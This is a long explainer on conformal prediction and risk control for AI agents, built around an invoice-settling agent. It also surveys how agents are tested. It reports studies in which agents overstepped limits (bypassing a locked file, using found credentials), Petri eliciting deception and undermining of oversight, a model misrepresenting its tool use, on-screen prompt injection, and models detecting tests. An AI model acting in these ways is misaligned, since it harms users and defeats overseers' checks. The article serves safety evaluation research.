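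Each function can also represent a shift in the population. Suppose "the supplier makes a threat" is one of the features, and threats become three times as common before Easter while disputes with threats otherwise stay the same. Coverage would remain at 90%. But the wholesaler has to choose the features beforehand and gets no protection against shifts outside the class. For very flexible classes, the guarantee also becomes approximate.

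A third option leaves the calibration step alone and changes the score, for example by dividing each error by the error a second model predicts for that dispute. Intervals are then wider where the second model predicts larger errors. This takes little extra work, but only the marginal guarantee is certain. Any improvement for individual cases depends on the second model, which may be least accurate on unfamiliar disputes.

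The other main route that *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) distinguishes is local weighting, which gives more influence to calibration disputes that resemble the new one. It needs a measure of resemblance, and it relies on fewer cases because dissimilar ones hardly count. Colombo tested it on four datasets with a coverage target of 95%. Average coverage was between 93.0% and 94.1%, and the estimated variation in coverage between cases was about the same as with the plain method.

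Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control*, limit how far coverage strays. Their method considers the miss rate in each neighbourhood of similar cases and keeps the root mean square of these rates, in which large ones count more heavily, at or below α. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar disputes, the miss rates are 5% and 55%. If neighbourhoods matched those two groups, the root mean square would be

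√(0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55²) ≈ 18%,

well above 10%, so the intervals would have to widen. With a 10% limit, at most a quarter of neighbourhoods can have a miss rate of 20% or more, whereas the ordinary guarantee allows half. Still, the olive-oil dispute could lie in the bad quarter, and someone has to decide what counts as a neighbourhood.

Lee and Ren work with neighbourhoods because each past case usually has only one outcome, too few to show how the miss rate varies between exact cases. They note that earlier work achieved the stronger guarantee for exact cases when the data include repeated outcomes for each case. Replays supply repeated outcomes for each file, so such a guarantee may be possible for predictions about the agent's own behaviour, though not for the amount owed.

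If the wholesaler only wants to know how uneven its coverage is, it can use the method in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026). It records whether the interval for each test case contained the right answer, then trains a classifier to predict this from the case's features. If coverage is 90% everywhere, no classifier can beat a constant prediction of 90%. If one does, coverage varies, and the size of the classifier's advantage gives a conservative estimate of how much.

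They tried this on simulated data with eight features, only one of which affected the spread of outcomes. With 1,500 test cases, the classifier estimated that coverage was off target by 9.1 percentage points on average, close to the true 9.8. A common check that clusters similar cases and compares coverage between clusters gave only 1.6 points. It gave 1.4 points for intervals with perfect conditional coverage, so its results barely distinguished those intervals from the flawed ones.

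A diagnostic can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out, because a better classifier might find variation that the diagnostic's classifier missed. It also doesn't fix the problems it reveals, and Braun and colleagues found that methods with better conditional coverage often give larger prediction sets.

Colombo proposes a different diagnostic, the variance of coverage between cases, estimated from each case's nearest neighbours. The estimates on the four datasets ranged from about 0.007 to 0.015. Estimates this small are hard to interpret because, for a sample of 200, the method averages over only five neighbours, and chance alone would then give a variance of about 0.0095 even if coverage were exactly 95% everywhere.

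### Whether the guarantee misleads

Some critics accept the mathematics but think the guarantee misleads people making decisions about individuals. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2024) cites a Nature Medicine commentary that starts from the fact that every patient is unique and then recommends conformal prediction as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty". Because the prediction set depends on the patient's data, it is easy to assume that the stated rate is also specific to that patient, when it applies to the population.

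In posts that Hullman (2024) discusses in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, Ben Recht argues that marginal guarantees are often of little use. He also argues that acting on predictions can change the population and so break exchangeability. This could happen if suppliers learn which excuses the agent accepts. Recht thinks being able to correct a mistake matters more than the accuracy of the interval. That is plausible for an invoice, where the wholesaler might deduct an overpayment from the next bill, but much less plausible for surgery.

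Hullman grants these limitations but objects to judging the method without asking what people would use instead. A doctor who sees only a model's top diagnosis may fixate on it, while a doctor who sees a set of three may consider one they had overlooked. The size of the set also indicates how uncertain the model is. Hullman adds that critics often attack only the simplest version and ignore the methods that guarantee coverage by group or by class of answer.

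Some evidence supports the defenders. Researchers replying to Hullman's post described a preregistered randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with sets of a fixed size. Both kinds had the same coverage, so the benefit probably came from varying the set size with the model's uncertainty, not from the guarantee. In *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) combined conformal scores with demand forecasts to manage an online grocer's stock, and report better reliability at lower cost. But in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) still describe the sets' value for human decisions as elusive, because it is unclear how coverage relates to what decision makers want.

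Much of the disagreement depends on who bears the errors. A grocer restocks thousands of times and the wholesaler settles 3,000 disputes a year, so a reliable average keeps their total losses predictable. The olive-oil supplier may have only one dispute, and a patient has only one diagnosis, so they don't have many cases over which errors can average out.

Someone who needs a probability for that one case has to add assumptions. Deliu and Liseo contrast the conformal guarantee, which concerns the long run, with a Bayesian interval, whose probability is conditional on the data already observed. The wholesaler could build a Bayesian model of how lateness, conflicting notes and threats affect the amount owed, and use it to calculate a probability for the olive oil dispute. That probability would be only as good as the model, and the wholesaler would have little data to check the model against,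 because no earlier dispute combined all these features.

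## Setting the threshold at which an agent acts alone

The wholesaler also needs a rule for when its agent should pay without asking anyone, which an interval for the amount owed does not provide. In one arrangement, called selective action, each action the agent proposes gets a risk score between 0 and 1. The agent carries out the action if the score is below a threshold and otherwise refers the case to a person. The score could come from a second model that reads the file, or from how often the agent's decision changes when the wholesaler replays the case.

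The wholesaler can use conformal risk control to choose the threshold. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended conformal prediction from missed answers to other kinds of loss, including harmful actions.

### The threshold rule

Suppose the clerks have labelled 600 payments that the agent proposed, and judged 30 of them wrong. Any wrong payment counts as harmful here, including one that is wrong by less than the £200 that makes an error serious. For a given threshold, a payment's loss is 1 if it is harmful and its score is below the threshold, and 0 otherwise. With n labelled payments and a tolerated rate α, the rule picks the highest threshold for which

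(sum of losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With n = 600 and α = 1%, the sum of losses can be at most 5, because 6/601 is just under 1% and 7/601 is over it. The wholesaler therefore sorts the 30 harmful payments by score and sets the threshold at the sixth lowest, which leaves five below it.

| Labelled payments | Harmful ones allowed below the threshold, α = 1% | α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | No action allowed | 1 |
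| 99 | 0 | 4 |
| 600 | 5 | 29 |
| 3,000 | 29 | 149 |

If α = 1% and there are fewer than 99 labelled payments, the left side exceeds 1% even when the losses sum to zero, so the agent must refer every payment.

The proof resembles the one for conformal prediction:

1. Imagine that the clerks had also labelled the next payment, making 601. A threshold with at most six harmful payments below it would keep the average loss under 1%.
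2. If the 601 payments are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of them. Its expected loss under that threshold is therefore at most 6/601.
3. Nobody has labelled the next payment yet, so the rule assumes the worst and adds a loss of 1 for it. The threshold it picks is never higher than the imagined one.
4. Lowering a threshold can only turn executed payments into referrals, so it cannot increase the loss.

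The guarantee holds however inaccurate the risk score is, but a less accurate score leads to more referrals. If the scores were random, the agent would carry out only about a fifth of its proposed payments before reaching the sixth harmful one.

The 1% is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases, like the coverage rate in conformal prediction (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). With a single set of 600 labelled payments, there is about a 44% chance that the true rate is above 1%, and about an 11% chance that it is above 1.5%. To be 95% confident that the rate is no more than 1%, the wholesaler can allow only one harmful payment below the threshold instead of five. Angelopoulos and colleagues found similar variation when they used 1,000 calibration images and a target of missing 10% of the area of gut polyps. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed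 share averaged 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

The rule also works for losses in pounds. The agent cannot pay more than £5,000 on one invoice, so £5,000 replaces the 1 in the formula as the largest possible loss. If the wholesaler tolerates an average loss of £20 per proposed payment, the overpayments below the threshold can total at most £20 × 601 − £5,000 = £7,020.

### What the 1% is a share of

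The rule limits harmful payments made by the agent alone to 1% of all the payments it proposes. If the agent carries out 40% of its proposals and refers the rest, up to 1%/40% = 2.5% of the payments it makes alone may be harmful.

A manager would probably prefer a bound on that second figure, the share of executed payments that are harmful. The proof doesn't cover it, because the proof requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises, and this share can fall as well as rise. Suppose one threshold lets through 10 payments, one of them harmful, and a higher one lets through 100, two of them harmful. The share falls from 10% to 2%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a loss can move in both directions, the rule can miss its target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof doesn't need a one-directional loss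 if the choice of threshold is stable enough, which roughly means that adding or removing one case barely changes the expected loss.

A simpler solution is to set a stricter target. If the wholesaler wants at most 1% of executed payments to be harmful and expects the agent to execute 40%, it needs α = 0.4%, which allows one harmful payment below the threshold. The stricter threshold reduces the share of payments the agent executes, so the wholesaler has to recheck the calculation and may need to lower α further.

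The two shares are easy to confuse. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, applied conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. They used the formula above, with all proposed actions in the denominator. Yet they write that setting α at 0.01 ensures that on average "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful", which the formula does not guarantee.

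### A test on phone agents

In CORA, one model scores the risk of each proposed action, given the current screen and the user's goal. If the score is too high, a second model recommends cancelling the action, asking the user to confirm it, or having the agent reconsider. Both models treat text on the screen as untrusted, so that a malicious pop-up is less likely to override the user's instructions.

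Feng and colleagues also built a benchmark, Phone-Harm, with 150 harmful tasks and 150 harmless ones. In a third of the harmful tasks, the user asks for something harmful; in another third, on-screen text is meant to redirect the agent; and in the rest, the agent is liable to make a dangerous mistake, such as buying an app unprompted.

On the harmful tasks, 4.37% of all steps were both harmful and executed when CORA protected the agent AutoGLM, compared with 3.58% when AutoGLM ran alone. With CORA, the agent executed 80% of steps, compared with 44% without it. The paper calls this share the "Goal Achievement Rate", but as the paper defines it, the rate doesn't measure whether the agent achieved any goals. Among executed steps, the paper reports that 5.34% were harmful with CORA and 6.42% without it. These figures need caution because, for three of the eight systems compared, the reported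 share among executed steps is lower than the share among all steps, which is arithmetically impossible.

Phone-Harm does not test the guarantee, because its tasks come from a different source than the calibration data. A separate check on 1,075 held-out steps is a closer test. With a target of 5%, harmful executed actions made up 2.42% of the steps, while the agent executed 90% of its proposals. But in another comparison at the same threshold, the harmful share was 5.67%, above the target. Feng and colleagues do not explain the difference. The second model may have released some actions that the first had stopped, which the formula does not cover.

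The protection also causes many false alarms on some tasks. On MobileRisk, a public benchmark, CORA caught 76% of the unsafe cases but flagged 54% of the safe ones.

### From single steps to whole runs

The agent may take 20 steps to settle one dispute, including emails to the supplier and changes to the ledger. If each step has at most a 1% chance of executing a harmful action, the expected number of harmful actions is at most 20 × 1% = 0.2 per dispute, or 600 a year over 3,000 disputes. If the steps were independent, up to about 18% of disputes would involve at least one harmful action. *Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) uses the same sum over steps to bound how often an agent's steps exceed their budget.

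Steps in the same run are rarely independent, since an agent that misreads the contract at step 3 may act on the mistake at steps 8 and 15. These steps therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases, just as disputes from one supplier do.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, avoid this problem by treating each complete run as one case. The runs must be exchangeable with one another, but the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way. If step j has risk score Sⱼ, the score for the run is

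1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − S_T),

where T is the number of steps. Twenty steps with a score of 0.02 each give a run score of 0.33. A run counts as a failure if any step fails, and the threshold rule is the same as before. The wholesaler would need 600 fully checked runs instead of 600 checked steps. It would also have to hold back each payment until the run is over, because the full score isn't available earlier. Opoku and Banahene add an alarm that can stop a run partway, but its guarantee limits false alarms, not missed failures.

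The researchers tested the method on a simple agent that looks up passages, sometimes uses a counting tool, and answers questions. Partway through, they made the tasks harder and the retrieval less reliable. They aimed to have at most 8% of all runs be both accepted and faulty.

| Method | Runs accepted and faulty after the change |
|---|---|
| Calibrated on the final answer only | 35.5% |
| Calibrated on whole runs, with no adjustment for the change | 22.9% |
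| Full ToolChain-CRC, which gives more weight to similar past runs | 5.5% |

Calibrating on whole runs was therefore not enough by itself once the tasks changed. The full method met the target mainly by intervening in 86% of the tasks. If the 5.5% is a share of all runs, as the paper's definition implies, about 40% of the few runs it accepted were faulty. The test also included no commercial language model, so it provides little evidence of how the method would perform on a modern agent.

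### A new threshold or model changes later cases

Calibration on saved runs also misses situations that arise only after the threshold changes. If the wholesaler raises the threshold, the agent will send some emails that it previously referred to a clerk, and it will then have to handle the suppliers' replies.

In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) chose how uncertain a robot must be before it asks an expert for help. They tested every candidate threshold on complete tasks and kept only those whose failure counts would be very unlikely if the true failure rate exceeded the target. Task success was on average 9 to 11 percentage points higher than for a similar robot that never asks for help, and the method met its target in most settings.

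Testing several thresholds takes many runs. Suppose the wholesaler compares ten thresholds and wants 95% confidence that none of those it approves has a failure rate above 1%. Each threshold then has to pass at the 0.5% level (5% divided by ten), which takes 528 runs without a failure. The wholesaler can replay the same 528 saved disputes at each threshold, but someone has to invent the suppliers' new replies.

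Replacing the model causes the same problem on a larger scale. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with an old decision rule whose risk is already acceptable and use its record to decide how far a new rule may differ from it. They cap the new rule's probability of each action at β times the old rule's probability, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

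Suppose in disputes with contradictory delivery notes, the old agent pays 10% of the time and refers the rest, while the new one pays 60% of the time. With β = 2, the cap reduces the weight on paying from 60 to 20 and leaves the weight on referring at 40. After rescaling, the agent pays a third of the time.

The method chooses β by estimating the harm under each candidate value from the old record, giving more weight to actions that the new agent would take more often. It starts from the most cautious value and raises β as long as the estimate, with an allowance for the unknown next case, stays at or below α, the chosen limit. The guarantee is slightly looser than α, by an amount that depends on how much the chosen β would change if one past case were replaced. In a synthetic task modelled on designing biological molecules, more than 80% of an uncontrolled model's proposals broke the constraints.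 The method kept the rate close to the chosen limit, and moderate limits improved the designs because the model wasted fewer attempts.

The wholesaler would need to know how likely each version of the agent is to take each action, which a commercial provider may not disclose. The method also assumes that only the agent's behaviour changes, so the guarantee can fail if suppliers respond to the new version by making more threats. Prinster and colleagues note that their guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average rather than in each particular case.

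### How the guarantee lapses

A conformal guarantee can fail even when the cases and the model stay the same, for example after a change in temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely answers. Suppose a model gives "pay" a probability of 0.7 and "refuse" 0.3, and the calibrated threshold keeps every answer above 0.2 in the prediction set. Halving the temperature changes the probabilities to about 0.84 and 0.16, so "refuse" drops out of the set without any new evidence about the dispute.

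In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured this effect in eight small language models. They combined four temperatures with three levels of numerical precision, since operators often store a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, they fixed the deployment settings at low temperature and low precision and varied the calibration settings. The target was 90% coverage.

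| Calibration settings | Average coverage on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Same as in use | 90.2% |
| Different, average over the other 11 combinations | 63.9% |
| Different, worst combination | 50.8% |

The damage varied a lot between datasets and models. On a set of phone commands, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target, and in some other combinations a mismatch raised coverage above the target. The wholesaler therefore can't apply a standard correction. It can either keep the settings fixed and recalibrate whenever they change, or calibrate under every combination it might use and keep the most cautious threshold. The second option restored coverage in nearly all of Doula and Mühlhäuser's tests but produced larger answer sets.

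These results concern sets of answers to multiple-choice questions, but a language model's risk score could shift in the same way. A much longer file could also shift the score, so if the calibration disputes had five emails each and the next one has 200, the same score may no longer indicate the same risk.

Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Surface Statistics* that the guarantee can also weaken sharply when a model is given questions from a different field. They tested this by calibrating on one academic subject and testing on another. Their scores use information from inside the model as well as its final answers. These scores gave a better balance between missed answers and the size of the answer sets, most clearly when the subject changed, but they do not claim that better scores restore the guarantee.

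### Adjusting as results come in

If conditions keep changing, the wholesaler can adjust its calibration after each case. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a simple way to do this. The method replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working value αₜ, which it updates after case t:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the correct amount and 0 if not, and γ is a step size, which they set at 0.005. With a target of 10%, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel out one miss.

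This works without exchangeability because the method corrects itself. If αₜ falls below zero, the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the interval becomes empty and must miss. So αₜ always stays close to the range from 0 to 1, which means that the total number of misses can never stray far from the target. After T cases, the share of misses differs from α by at most

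(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

*When World Models Lie* (2026), which uses the method for safety analysis, stresses that this bound holds however the data arise. But the bound takes a long time to become useful. Starting at 10% with γ = 0.005, it is 181/T, or about 6 percentage points after a year's 3,000 disputes. Getting within 1 point takes about six years. A larger γ tightens the bound sooner but makes the intervals fluctuate more.

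Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock market volatility. For Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, a fixed threshold failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method kept coverage close to 90% over two-year windows. Their bound on errors over shorter periods relied on strong assumptions about how conditions change. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), removed several of these assumptions, including the need to know the size of the change beforehand.

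Traders learn each day's volatility by the next day, but the wholesaler might discover a wrong payment months later or never. If it adjusted the agent's action threshold in this way, unnoticed wrong payments would count as harmless and loosen the threshold. Feedback is also weakest for the payments where it matters most, because a clerk checks every referred dispute but nobody routinely checks the payments that the agent makes alone. The wholesaler could audit a random sample of them, but auditing one in ten of 1,200 such payments gives only 120 results a year, too few for a useful bound.

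An adaptive action threshold would also let harm rise to the level the wholesaler tolerates. With a 1% target, one harmful payment tightens the threshold as much as 99 harmless proposals loosen it. If the agent makes few mistakes, the threshold keeps loosening until 1% of proposals lead to harmful payments or the agent refers nothing.

Even an exactly correct long-run rate is an average, so the wholesaler can't learn anything from it about the olive-oil dispute. The method can also apply its corrections to the wrong cases. After a miss on a foreign-currency dispute, it widens the interval for the next dispute, which will usually be an ordinary one in pounds that didn't need a wider interval.

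## Testing situations that have not yet occurred

The methods so far all rely on disputes the wholesaler has already received. But if the Good-Turing estimate is right, about 15% of its next disputes will be of a new type. To test the agent on such disputes before they arrive, the wholesaler can alter the records of real disputes, have another model write new ones, or run a new version of the agent on recent real work. Each source favours some kinds of case over others, which affects what the results mean.

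### Altering the records of real cases

A replay repeats a saved case, sometimes with one detail changed. Another option is to keep the beginning of a real case and invent the rest. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, did this with coding agents:

1. They took 100 sessions from a public collection of people's work with a coding agent, with at most four sessions from any one software project.
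2. They wrote three briefs, each describing a situation to steer towards. In one, the agent needs to edit a file that turns out to be locked.
3. A language model chose a natural point at which to cut each session.
4. An auditor model continued from the cut for up to three exchanges, playing the user and inventing the results of the agent's commands.
5. A judge model read the whole record but scored only what the agent did after the cut.

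Lim and Neo ran 100 sessions with each combination of three briefs and three agents, for a total of 900 runs. The agents got around the locked file in 87% to 94% of runs. They may have mistaken the lock for a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the 100 sessions with a written rule against editing read-only files. With the rule in place, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, still tried to bypass the lock in 13 runs.

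The method missed some failures because the agent never had the opportunity to fail. In another brief, a nearby file contained a colleague's login details, and the agents used them in only 1% to 6% of runs. But in some runs the agent never gave a command that would have revealed the details. If that happened in half the runs, a rate of 3% overall would mean 6% among the runs in which the agent saw them. The wholesaler should therefore record whether each test gave the agent an opportunity to go wrong.

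Altered records also resemble the past. If the wholesaler adds an Easter threat to an old dispute, the dispute still starts with a familiar supplier and form of contract.

### Letting another model write the scenarios

Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, can test a model without records of real situations. An auditor model reads a short instruction, then invents a situation, plays the user and makes up the tools' responses. A judge model scores the result. Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 instructions. The behaviors it elicited included deception and attempts to undermine oversight.

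Petri searches broadly for bad behaviour, while its companion tool Bloom measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. A model reads a description of the behaviour, with any examples, and works out what to measure.
2. It writes scenarios that might draw the behaviour out.
3. It plays out each scenario with the model under test.
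4. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

To test Bloom, the researchers instructed models to show ten odd habits, such as flattery, and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine of the habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. Habits planted by instruction may be easier to find than ones that emerge in training, so nine out of ten probably overstates Bloom's ability to detect habits.

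The main bias comes from the model that generates the tests. One of the planted habits was growing more cheerful as a conversation went on. When GPT-5 played out the scenarios, the instructed and ordinary models differed by only about 1 point out of 10, compared with about 6 points when other models played them out. A tester who used only GPT-5 would have barely detected the habit. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) likewise warns that what an auditor draws out can depend on the context the auditor receives. The wholesaler should use more than one generating model and keep their results separate.

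Invented scenarios can be implausible. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that an unguided auditor may create suspiciously convenient tools, obviously fake results and unrealistic users. Human review can remove some of these flaws. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), people screened machine-written scenarios before use, and five raters per scenario gave them an average of 4.10 out of 5 for realism.

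Starting from a real record seems to help more. Lim and Neo had a model compare test records with real sessions and pick the more realistic of each pair. It picked scenarios written from scratch 29% of the time and continuations of real sessions 42% of the time. It picked the real sessions that had been continued 43% of the time.

Anthropic has since connected Bloom to Petri and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

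### Simulating a release from recent use

OpenAI has tried to predict how a new model will behave by running it on recent conversations with the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use these steps:

1. Sample recent conversations at random and cut each one after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
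3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the grading method and record the rate of each kind of misbehaviour as a forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations the same way and compare.

One study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the real rate of one kind rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. The usual alternative is to test a new model on prompts that have caused trouble before. Where both methods made a prediction, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the test on difficult prompts.

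Predicting the size of the rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than a no-change baseline in only 11 of 20 categories. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software environments, not from changes in what users asked. This matters for the invoice agent, which depends heavily on its tools. In a later experiment on coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a model simulate the tools' responses. A perfect imitation would pass for a real run 50% of the time. The simulated runs did so 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the model had access to the original record, a matching copy of the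 code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

The wholesaler could run each new version of its agent on last quarter's disputes. Of the three sources, past disputes best represent ordinary trade, so they include few rare cases. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear

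A test with no failures can still contain near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use them to predict failures in a much larger number of cases. For each test prompt, they estimate the chance that it draws out the bad behaviour, then extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts:

1. Estimate the probability pᵢ that prompt i produces the behaviour.
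2. Convert it to a score, ψᵢ = −log(−log pᵢ).
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of prompts, 1/n, that score at least as high, and fit the straight line

log(1/n) = aψ + b.

4. Extend the line to a larger n and convert back to a probability:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

p(n) is a forecast for the most dangerous of n prompts. The method relies on a theorem from extreme value theory that the upper tail of a distribution takes one of a few standard shapes under fairly general conditions. The straight line fits one of those shapes.

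Suppose the wholesaler tests 1,000 generated disputes. The most dangerous has a 1% chance of causing a serious error, and the tenth most dangerous has a 0.1% chance. Extending a line through those two points gives a 4.6% chance for the most dangerous of 10,000 disputes and 13% for the most dangerous of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on whether Claude models would reveal how to make dangerous substances. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, their forecast of the worst prompt's probability was within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the settings they tried, the figure was 72%. A factor of ten is a wide margin, which for the 13% forecast runs from 1.3% to 100%.

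The total risk can be high even if the risk in each case is low. If there are 3,000 disputes in a year and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going badly wrong, there is a 26% chance that at least one will.

For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a particular harmful text directly from the model. The wholesaler can't do this for an agent's 20-step run, so it would have to replay a dispute thousands of times to estimate a 0.1% chance. It could reduce the number of replays by stopping early on disputes that look safe.

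The method also assumes that test prompts and future prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues tested it on up to a thousand times as many prompts, but not on different kinds of prompts. If suppliers learn what works on the agent, the line no longer applies. Williams and colleagues have since suggested studying rare failures by sampling more heavily from the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correcting for the oversampling. This would need fewer runs but still depend on past conversations.

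### Judging a case with no answer key

An invented dispute comes without a known correct answer, so the wholesaler needs another way to grade the agent's decision. It can start with written criteria, such as whether the agent paid more than the contract allows or made a promise it had no authority to make.

The wording of the criteria affects how often a person agrees with the judge model. In one of Lim and Neo's briefs, the user only asked questions, and the judge had to flag any run in which the agent edited a file. A person who checked ten verdicts disagreed with three because the edits affected only comments or documents. By that person's standard, about 55% of the judge's positive verdicts were correct. Lim and Neo kept the stricter rule and attributed the disagreement to the person misreading it. For the other two briefs, the person and the judge agreed on all 18 cases that the person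 could decide, but the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 15%.

When the criteria don't settle a dispute, the wholesaler can ask several clerks to decide it independently. If they disagree, the agent may also be right to refer the case. A panel is slow, so most tests of this size use a model as judge and have people check a sample. Gupta and colleagues compared model judges' scores with human scores on 40 conversations. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86, and the next best had 0.75.

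Even a fairly good judge gives many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose the agent is wrong in 1% of disputes, and the judge catches 90% of the errors but also flags 5% of the correct decisions. It will flag 0.9% + 4.95% = 5.85% of disputes, and only about 15% of those will be real errors. A clerk should check the flagged disputes, along with a sample of the rest to estimate how many errors the judge misses. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found that a stronger judge was no better at detecting tampering that the test questions did not probe.

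Automatic graders can fail badly too. τ-bench, the customer service test, checks whether the agent leaves the database in the right state. To find that state, its grader resets the database and carries out the reference solution, but it never restores the agent's changes. This is harmless when the grader runs once, as intended. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) ran the grader again after each session, so the second run compared the reference solution with itself. Correcting the error cut the success rate over 4,320 runs from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed which agent ranked first.

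Chen recommends testing the grader on cases with known answers. An agent that does nothing should fail. The reference solution should pass, as should an answer that uses an accepted alternative spelling. The wholesaler could run the same checks in an afternoon.

### Comparing answers to related cases

Even when nobody knows the right answer to a case, a tester can often say how the answers to two related cases should compare. Software engineers call checking these relations metamorphic testing. If the wholesaler changes only the supplier's name in a test case, the agent's decision should stay the same. If the wholesaler makes the delivery a day later, the deduction should not shrink. When the agent fails such a check, at least one of the two decisions is wrong, but an agent that is consistently wrong can still pass every check.

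Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models six business scenarios, each describing a correlation that did not show what caused what. In one, a firm adopted AI and its staff wrote reports 40% faster, but the firm had also changed its workflow. Okumura compared the models' answers when asked to examine the evidence academically with their answers when asked to give practical advice for a management decision, running each combination ten times.

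| Model | Kept causal caution, academic framing | Practical framing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% |

A response counted as cautious if it gave a specific reason to doubt the causal claim. Five of the six practical prompts asked for a recommendation or an argument to support one, and only 1 of the 200 responses to these five prompts was cautious. In a second experiment, Okumura followed the practical answers with a one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationships. This raised the share of cautious answers to between 73.3% and 100%, so the models could identify reasons for doubt.

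The academic prompt also told the models to consider causal relationships, which may explain part of the gap. The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the models under test. It gave the same score as Okumura on 90% of 50 responses, but it had written all 50 itself. Still, the drop is too large to ignore. An agent might correctly explain in a quiz why a late delivery doesn't prove that the driver was at fault, then overlook the point when told to settle the invoice. The wholesaler should word its tests like the agent's real work.

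### When the model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, can break exchangeability. Suppose the agent never pays a fraudulent invoice when it suspects a test, but pays 10% of them otherwise. The wholesaler could run 10,000 tests without a failure and calculate a very low upper bound on the failure rate. That bound would be correct only for invoices that the agent suspects are tests, so the wholesaler could not rely on it for real ones.

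Models are good at telling tests from real conversations when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of test records and real conversations. The models' AUC for telling the two apart ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It classified their simulations from real use as tests at a rate much closer to the rate for real conversations.

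These measurements have their own biases. Li and colleagues found that every model they compared judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most natural. Which model had written a real conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores.

Recognising a test when asked is also different from noticing it unprompted and acting on it. In Lim and Neo's 900 runs, the agents said only five times that they suspected a test, and never with certainty. This count is a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

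Developers mostly respond by making tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more carefully written instructions and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible actions. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models voiced awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real use. When a model compared test records with real ones, it picked the test record as more realistic 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%.

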